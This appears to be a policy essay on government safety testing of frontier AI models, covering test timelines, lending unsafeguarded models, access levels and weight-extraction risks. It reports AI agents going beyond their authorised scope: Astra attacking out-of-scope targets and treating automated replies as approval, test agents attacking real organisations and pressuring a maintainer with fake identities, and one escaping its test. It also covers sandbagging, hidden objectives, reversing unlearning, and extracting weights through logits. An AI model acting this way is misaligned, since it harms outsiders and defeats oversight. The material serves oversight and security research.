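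Some collaborations last longer. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. The two met roughly once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can yield more than a single pre-launch test does.

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that developers had disclosed and found that many models had outside tests but no stated duration. For GPT-4o, outside testing began in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch. miclchen also warns that access seven days before a launch doesn't mean seven days of testing.

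UK AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview don't give the length of the institute's access. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set a limit of 30 calendar days in 2026, or about 21 working days, which is close to the European minimum.

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the particular model or repeat tests that failed. A short deadline affects ready-made tasks less, since testers can run many attempts at once. A range like The Last Ones is therefore easier to fit into a week than an investigation of an ability that nobody expected the model to have.

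Developers have commercial and practical reasons to keep the testing period short. A long test can delay a release, and it occupies employees, who have to supervise the outside testers and maintain the security measures around their access. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the testers study something different from what the company deploys.

The risk of delay is the strongest of these reasons for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. The staffing burden is real but can be reduced. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard protocols to avoid renegotiating the terms each time. Changes to the model are a weak argument for a short test. They better support starting early and testing the final version again, as UK AISI's experience with the two Mythos checkpoints suggests.

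### What successes and failures prove

If a model completes a task and the transcript shows no shortcut, it can do that task under those conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound on the model's ability. The result doesn't show how well the ability carries over to other settings. For example, Mythos Preview's three complete attacks on an undefended range showed that it could carry out a long attack on its own, but not how it would fare against a bank with a security team.

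A failure is harder to interpret because it has so many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, refused, misunderstood a faulty prompt or worked with poor tools. The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

P(no success in *n* attempts) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts in a test about 35% of the time. An attacker who made 20 attempts with the same model would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Even after ten straight failures, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true success rate of up to 26%.

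More attempts don't help if each one stops too soon. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no observed plateau. Mythos Preview was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

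UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 shows how a token limit can affect results. The institute had six cyber tasks that it estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but not the sixth. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A tester who had kept the limit would have underestimated what the model could do for a better-funded attacker.

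Cooling Tower is a less direct case, because a newer checkpoint succeeded where the earlier one had failed. The April result may have been accurate for the version tested, but officials who took it as a limit on what "Mythos Preview" could do would have been wrong by May, weeks later.

A model's failure at a task can still be evidence that it lacks an ability. Testers are less likely to have missed an ability if they make many attempts with large budgets, good tools, safeguards off and enough time to repair broken tests. Deeper access to the model's internals can also help. A report that a model "could not" do something is therefore only useful to a government if it also includes the version, the number of attempts, the budget and the time available.

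Holding the weights would solve only part of this problem. A government with its own copy could keep testing after the developer closed the account, and could keep its test questions private from the developer. It would still need good tasks, skilled staff and enough computing power. If a test's main weakness is that it lasted only a week, longer access would fix that without giving another party custody of the weights.

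## Models with safeguards removed, and the risk of lending them to testers

A government learns little from testing a model for a dangerous ability if the model refuses to attempt the task. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that request, but an attacker who got past them could use the model's full ability. Testers therefore ask developers to lend them models with some of the safeguards removed. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so no one else gains custody of them, but people outside the company can now use a more dangerous system than any customer can get. In July 2026, agents running on such models took unauthorised action from a British government test system against real people and organisations.

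### What developers remove

Refusals can hide how capable a model is. OpenAI tested two of its models with jailbreaks, requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, that asked for help with hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who relied on such requests would get help from Sol almost five times as often as from Astra, and might conclude that Sol was the more dangerous model.

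The models' ranking reverses when their safeguards are removed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests that UK AISI published in December on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra took over the research part of the network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time.

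The most thorough of several ways developers can loosen their controls is to supply a "helpful-only" model, which Charnock and colleagues define as a version without harmlessness training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse. Because training changes the weights, a helpful-only model is a different checkpoint from the one customers use. Testing it gives a good idea of what the underlying model could do for someone who removed its refusals, but the released version may perform differently.

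Switching off the classifiers, as developers do for UK AISI's cyber tests, is a smaller change because it does not alter the weights. The model keeps its trained refusals, so it may still decline some of the testers' tasks.

A developer can also raise an account's usage limits. Charnock and colleagues note that ordinary limits can prevent testers from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Long tasks need a lot of capacity. A typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A higher limit lets whoever controls the account do more with the model, though it doesn't make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

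Finally, a developer can show testers the model's raw chain of thought. Unlike the other changes, this doesn't make the model more compliant, but detailed outputs can make a model easier to copy.

NIST doesn't specify which of these changes developers make to the models they frequently lend CAISI, and the difference affects how risky the loan is. A helpful-only model may assist with biology, hacking or anything else it knows about. An ordinary model with only its cyber classifiers off may still refuse to help with a pathogen, and the developer can keep the model's biology filters running.

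### An unrequested attack by GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's pre-release study of GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), is the best public example of what testers gain from such a loan. It examined whether the model would attack targets without authorisation. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the victim uses.

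The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios. Most of them placed Astra partway through a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The instructions listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack, and the public internet wasn't among them. Astra wasn't actually connected to anything. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command, including replies from the software developers Astra tried to contact. The researchers ran each scenario five times with the cyber classifiers off and could read all of Astra's reasoning.

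Astra reached the last stage of a supply-chain attack, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No prompt asked for such an attack. Souly and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds for their scenarios because some runs used up their budget while the model was still stuck at an earlier stage. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its result is less certain than the other two.

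If the classifiers had been on, they would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The testers would have seen few attacks and couldn't have told whether Astra had attempted few or the classifiers had blocked the rest. This matters to a government because jailbreaks can get past classifiers, and classifiers may miss an attack that doesn't look like one.

Access to the model's reasoning helped testers almost as much as the removal of the classifiers. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early tests, it asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic message to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as approval. Sometimes it went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. It also attacked some targets it had already classified as out of scope. A tester who saw only the commands could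 have attributed all of these attacks to a misunderstanding of the rules.

Unclear rules explained much of the unauthorised action. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra took unauthorised action in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50 without it, and those 4 are harder to attribute to unclear rules.

In UK AISI's scenarios, Astra was less obedient than Sol. OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope, in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, since routine coding puts much less pressure on a model than a hacking exercise that it keeps failing. But a government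 with only OpenAI's account would have expected Astra to be the more obedient model.

Souly and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and the public version of Astra has its classifiers on, so the 29.2% figure does not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra may also have detected signs that the environment was simulated and acted more freely because those signs implied that nobody could get hurt. The researchers accept that this may explain some of the behaviour, but they still consider the results concerning. They had designed the test after models did similar things on the real internet.

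### How a loan differs from a theft of the weights

A dishonest employee of the testing organisation can misuse the unsafeguarded model, and so can anyone who steals a tester's login. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, although they consider serious leaks by evaluators unlikely. Harm can also be unintended, because an agent on a badly isolated test machine may use the machine's network connection to attack outsiders.

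In each of these cases the danger lasts only as long as the access does. With a stolen login,

time exposed = the shorter of (time to detect the misuse + time to cut off access) and (time until the login expires).

A thief who copies the weights faces neither limit, and can run as many instances of the model as the available hardware allows.

A loan should also make misuse easier to detect, because the developer's servers can record each request, whereas the theft of a file may go unnoticed. However, the records help only if someone examines them, and developers preparing a model for testers often turn off the safeguards that would flag misuse, as OpenAI did with its account bans for UK AISI in 2025. A thief might therefore attract less attention with a tester's login than with an ordinary customer's. A developer could reduce this problem by leaving the classifiers on to record alerts without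 blocking anything.

Even brief access can do lasting damage, because closing the account doesn't take back attack code the model has already written or a list of software flaws it has already found. In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Someone with three days of undetected access could complete four such runs one after another, and more in parallel. That wouldn't amount to four break-ins at real companies, since the range had no human defenders and UK AISI had turned off some of Windows' standard protections.

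On balance, one theft of the weights is still much worse than one misuse of lent access, because the thief can keep producing new attacks indefinitely. But each new tester and login creates another opportunity for misuse.

### What went wrong in July 2026

Several cases that became public in July and August 2026 show how this exposure arises. Only one involved a government tester.

| Who ran the test | Government tester? | How the agents reached the internet | What they did outside the test |
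|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | UK AISI allowed it on purpose | Took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Irregular, a private security firm, testing OpenAI models | No | Configuration error | Broke into a real website |
| Anthropic, in another organisation's test environment | No | Configuration error | Gained access to the systems of three organisations |
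| OpenAI, in an internal test | No | The agents broke out of the test | Broke into Hugging Face |

In the British case, two deliberate settings made the actions possible. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the cyber classifiers were off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

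The figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 Sol runs went out of scope, while the other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) says that Sol used an access token that another company's agent had exposed. A government tester often runs unsafeguarded models from competing developers side by side, and if those models interacted, no single developer's logs would show the whole interaction.

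The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, so almost all of the exposure came from slow detection. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alert after detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. No system monitored the test as it ran. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

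Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that UK AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. His criticism of the missing sandboxing is fair. The institute's virtual machines kept the agents away from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out, but the machines did nothing to protect anyone else. The institute conceded that it had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

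The second part is easier to say in hindsight. The agents still had their trained refusals, and UK AISI had thought that models with such training didn't need an explicit warning against deceiving strangers. Three weeks earlier, UK AISI had described a routine search for configuration errors on its research platform, but such a search wouldn't have helped here because the dangerous setting was intentional.

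The contractor cases were simpler mistakes. Irregular meant its tests to run offline and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The false assurance may well have made that mistake more likely. As in the British case, the models had reduced safeguards. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and found no effects beyond the site's own data. It also told other developers about related incidents in the same test environment.

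Help Net Security similarly reports that, in the Anthropic case, a misconfiguration had left another organisation's test environment connected to the open internet while Anthropic was running cyber evaluations there. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own systems. Keeping unsafeguarded models away from government testers would therefore not have prevented most of these incidents, and a developer that refuses to lend a model still has to contain it during its own tests.

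### Protecting tester access, and the cost to the test

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes as tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how the institute designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped with the work. The pause set back British oversight, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models during it. The institute could still carry out the supply-chain study of Astra, because a test in which another model simulates the internet can't harm anyone outside.

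Developers kept cooperating. In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). By December, the institute had also published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled.

**Isolated networks.** Cutting the test off from the internet deals most directly with what happened in July, but it makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. The Zero Energy results suggest that this drawback is now modest for the strongest models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes UK AISI's statement that it ran all the evaluations with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.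 The models started on a machine equipped with standard hacking tools, and they built or repaired others as needed. A weaker model might fail only because it lacked a tool that it could have downloaded in a minute, so testers would have to provide a wide range of tools before they could conclude much from its failure.

Testers can still make mistakes in an isolated environment. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy gave the models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than UK AISI had intended. That made the task easier and weakened the result somewhat. Because the environment had no internet connection, the mistake affected only the test.

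Background checks on a tester's staff reduce the chance that an insider will misuse the model, and the tester can reduce it further by giving each employee only the access their job requires. These measures make the team smaller and slower, which is a serious drawback when the whole test may last a week. Background checks do not protect against stolen logins or agents that exceed their instructions.

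**Short-lived logins.** Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, a common practice in other industries. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen login, but it can also ruin a long test. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a login that expired every day would interrupt it at least once. Software can renew the login automatically, but a thief could then steal the renewal key instead. The July agents were running on authorised accounts, so expiring logins would have helped only if they had happened to cut off the runs before UK AISI did.

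**Live monitoring and shared alerts.** Software that monitors a test and blocks forbidden actions could have reduced the three days of exposure in July to minutes. But blocking makes the test less informative, because testers can't see what the agent would have done next, and an agent that notices the block may change its behaviour. Alerting the developer quickly has fewer drawbacks, and it lets the developer suspend the account and check whether the same model has misbehaved for other testers. On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing that would cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, the handling of login credentials, the conditions for stopping a test, and how testers report incidents. A firm reporting deadline would be an easy way to shorten the six-day delay.

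A complete log of every request, kept by the developer, is the best defence against a stolen login. It is also the hardest safeguard to reconcile with a classified test, because the log would contain any secrets the testers had written into the tasks.

Careful wording of the tasks may not keep secrets out of a developer's logs, which would also record whatever an agent discovers about the testers. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in one of its sandboxes. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

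As a compromise, the developer could record only the time, origin and volume of an account's activity, while the government keeps the contents. The July incident offers some support for this, because the first warning came from an unusual pattern of traffic and not from anyone reading the agents' messages. But the warning took three days to arrive, and an insider who misused the model during working hours, at a normal rate, would produce no unusual pattern. The government would therefore need its own reviewers, separate from the test team, to read the full logs. Alternatively, a few of the developer's employees could obtain security clearances to read them, which preserves the company's ability to spot misuse but requires the agency to trust those employees with its questions. Secure enclaves could keep the questions from the developer altogether, but the developer would then have to rely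 on the government to notice misuse of its model.

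## How much of the model a tester must see

A tester who sees only a model's answers can miss abilities that appear when someone reads its internal values or retrains it. A government doesn't need custody of the weights for either kind of test, because the developer can run them on its own servers and send back the results. It is less clear how often a government needs these tests. Retraining has exposed abilities that questioning missed, but for some purposes a large number of ordinary queries works better than examining the internals.

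### From answers to internals

Black-box access is enough for tests such as The Last Ones, and for running question sets, writing jailbreaks by hand and using software to search for prompts that get past refusals. Charnock and colleagues still call access black-box when the developer adds earlier checkpoints, unsafeguarded models or the raw chain of thought, because the tester sees only text.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't show that none remain, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Black-box testers also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, but gives it more credit because queries are easy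 to repeat and the answers show how the system would behave in practice, which examining its internals may not.

Grey-box access also gives the tester some of the model's internal values. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A black-box tester sees only the token the model picked, while a tester who also gets the log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) can see how likely the alternatives were. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, but a tester with the full set of probabilities could read the answer's probability after one query. The advantage shrinks for long tasks such as a 32-step attack, which can succeed in too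 many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

A grey-box tester may also see some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and the outputs of its safety classifiers. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning (further training on examples the tester supplies) at this level, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" should therefore state whether it includes fine-tuning, which may be the most valuable of these kinds of access.

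White-box access covers all the internals. Testers can read and change activations, retrain the model towards any objective and test the classifiers separately. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to any internal value would alter the output. Attack software can follow a gradient towards a successful attack instead of relying on trial and error.

Unrestricted white-box access also lets the tester copy the weights, and so gives the tester custody. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy it. In their comparison of techniques, de facto access permits every test that full white-box access does.

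### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and switchable classifiers | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
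| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses and control over how the model picks tokens | Tool configurations, run-time settings and details of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits, custom training objectives and direct access to classifiers | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data and filter thresholds | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test |

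They match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice ("best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), but acknowledge that the code can be read differently. In January 2026 they judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Companies had already offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities, to some outsiders. They also wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes almost entirely from models that anyone can download.

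A developer can't always make up for shallow access with detailed documentation. Charnock and colleagues note that a hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has the full training data. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so a tester given AL3 for only a week can do much less than that level of access suggests.

### Internal readings and retraining as a service

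Structured access makes AL2, and perhaps AL3, possible while keeping the weights in one place. The developer builds an interface that offers chosen operations on the model and returns only their results.

To read activations, the tester sends a text and names the layers to record. The developer's servers run the text through the model, record the values at those layers and send them back. The tester can instead upload a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something, such as a lie, from the activations. The servers apply the probe and return only its score.

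Retraining works similarly. The tester uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the tester questions the altered copy through the interface. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already sold this service to ordinary customers for GPT-3.5. The altered copy is another file of weights, but it stays with the existing custodian, who can delete it afterwards.

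Casper and colleagues also describe a "flexible query" scheme for tests that no fixed menu would cover. The developer gives the tester a complete mock model and mock data. The tester writes and debugs a test on these, then submits the finished program to run on the real model.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries or analyses for material that is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. These would reveal less than raw access, but the auditor would be relying on the AI system that wrote them.

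These schemes have a limit, because some readings, taken together, reveal the weights. A layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and a tester who sees enough different inputs with their products can work out the table by solving simultaneous equations. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and in 2024 they still considered designing a secure and flexible interface an open research problem.

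The developer sees any probes and retraining examples the tester uploads, just as it sees test questions, and the tester has to trust the developer to run the job as requested. Working on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave may reduce these problems.

### What retraining brings back

Casper and colleagues make a strong argument for deep access, but they survey other people's work, much of it on image classifiers and small models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports direct measurements. The researchers tried to erase knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using eight methods of "unlearning", or training meant to remove knowledge. They saved several versions from each method and added one model that others had published, which gave them 65 models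 to attack.

The researchers used eleven attacks to bring the knowledge back. Five searched for effective prompts, which a black-box tester could also do, at least in a simple form. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The researchers measured success by the share of multiple-choice biology questions the model answered correctly.

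The original model scored 70%, and the most successful unlearning method lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box tester could reasonably have reported that the model no longer had the knowledge. The best tampering attack, however, raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack. UK AISI staff on the team also tried the institute's own prompt attack, which they kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. No fine-tuning run used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps.

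Retraining more likely uncovered biology the models already knew than taught it to them. Some of the examples came from biology papers, so the models could have learned from them, but so few examples seem unlikely to teach a model that much, and the recovered scores stopped at about the original 70%.

These results matter most to a government worried about theft, since a test that doesn't retrain the model underestimates what a thief would gain. Tampering tests help less if the model will stay behind an interface. Che and colleagues tried to predict how vulnerable each model was to the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. All of these results come from variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

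### Hidden objectives and deliberate underperformance

Researchers also test auditing methods with games in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount that investigators with the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while those limited to the interface did not. The successful investigators had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which they needed, though it is often cited as a case for white-box access. If the training data alone was enough to reveal the objective, the developer could have shared the data and kept the weights.

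UK AISI ran a harder game with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic to find out whether testers can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Sandbagging would undermine any report that a model "could not" do something.

A red team prepared five models. Two of them, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally. To mislead the investigators, the red team also trained odd habits into its models, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. Anthropic's earlier game had no such decoys.

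The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three normal models of sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

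Access to activations didn't let the investigators identify sandbaggers reliably. Their probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but double negatives also triggered the probes. Retraining was more effective, since a single correct worked example from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

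A government that mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging. It can have the model fine-tuned on a few examples and then measure its performance. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this in the short term. It is the best remedy they found, and it doesn't require custody of the weights because a fine-tuning service would suffice.

The remedy depends on a correct example from the same kind of test. Retraining on other tasks failed, as did training the models not to refuse. A tester investigating an attack that no human has carried out may have no example, and one investigating a classified technique would have to show it to the developer. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike many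 real tasks.

In another respect, the game may have been too hard. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to fail might reveal this in its chain of thought.

### When internals add little

Goyal and colleagues asked how much access to a model an auditor needs if it has more of another resource. For each of three audit tasks, they varied three resources together: the number of model layers the auditor could see, the number of queries it could make, and what they call compute, the size of the neural network the auditor trained to reach a verdict.

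In the fairness test, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 classifiers for this test, each with fewer than 900 parameters. Seeing more layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it with little other information.

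**Manipulated responses.** Here a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The team used 1,500 tiny classifiers of the same design and scored the auditor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1.

An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much compute it had. Averaged over the other resources, access to the logit raised the score by 0.08, and access to the layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the question the model had actually processed. Together, these gains raised the average score to only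 about 0.7.

**Lies by language models.** The auditor judged whether replies from four open models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was an exception, as deeper layers kept helping. With 3,000 example replies but no hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 examples and 0.98 using all 3,000.

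Even an auditor with excellent access could be confident in a wrong result, because the detectors worked much less well on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With access to every layer and all the examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies. For one kind of lie, access to hidden layers made the detector worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to its training examples.

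Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together, and that developers and auditors can sometimes substitute one for another. Their results support this for the tasks they tried. A government checking a statistical claim about a model's answers should probably ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internals. A government checking whether a model lies gets most of the benefit of full white-box access from a single layer, which a developer can supply much more easily.

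In this study, more access meant reading more of a model's layers, and nobody retrained the models under audit. Che and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues got their best results from retraining, so their findings are largely compatible with this study's. Two of the three tasks also used classifiers vastly smaller than any frontier model, and none of the tasks tested for a dangerous capability. Given these limits, the study does not make a general case against deeper access.

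### What leaks back through the interface

Information that helps a tester can also help someone copy the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using only ordinary customer access.

They exploited the model's last step. Before choosing a token, the model has summarised the text so far in a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. It multiplies this list by a table of weights **W** to produce *l* logits, one for each token in the vocabulary:

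logits = **W** × hidden state.

Because *h* is much smaller than *l*, the logits can't vary freely. In the largest of the first LLaMA models, each response has 32,000 logits, but they can vary in only 8,192 independent directions. An attacker who collects slightly more than *h* responses finds that each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent directions gives *h*, which indicates the model's size. Standard matrix algebra then recovers **W**, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

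Commercial interfaces showed customers the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but let them raise the score of any token. The team used this to bring other tokens into the top few, a few at a time, and reconstruct the full list of logits. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $200, they found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that extracting its full final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block such attacks or make them more expensive.

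A grey-box tester with full logits would not need the workaround, so a developer that grants full logits allows the tester an attack it has blocked for its customers. That attack recovers only the final layer, which in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues say that later attacks might recover more, though, and a tester with activations from many layers would have much more information to use.

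### Output limits and imitation

A cap on outgoing data, like the one in RAND's 2024 advice, can protect the rest of the weights. The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. For one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes,

at 10 megabytes a second: 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours;

at 10 kilobytes a second: 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years.

The cap also works against carefully chosen queries, because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of independent numbers from much less than a terabyte of answers. A thief could settle for a compressed, less precise copy. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time needed from 3.2 years to about nine and a half months, still much longer than any test period agreed so far.

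A cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows some internal readings to be sent, but not all. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for one token take up about 16 kilobytes in a model as wide as the largest LLaMA. Sending them for every token of a 500-token reply would take almost 14 minutes. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply, and sending 3,000 such averages would take about 82 minutes. Running the tester's probe on the developer's side and returning only a score would use almost no capacity.

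Imitating a model takes far less data than stealing its weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copying a model faithfully, so that the copy responds like the original to every input, and matching its performance in a particular area. To match its performance, an imitator collects the model's answers and trains another model on them, which is called distillation. A million answers of 2,000 characters each come to about two gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to transfer at 10 kilobytes a second.

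The imitator still needs a capable model to start from, and the copy may be much worse than the original outside the area that the answers cover. Richer outputs probably make the copy better. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, the red team had to make strong models pass for a weaker one, and found it useful to train them on the weaker model's full probabilities instead of only its chosen tokens. Log-probabilities given to a tester could help an imitator in the same way.

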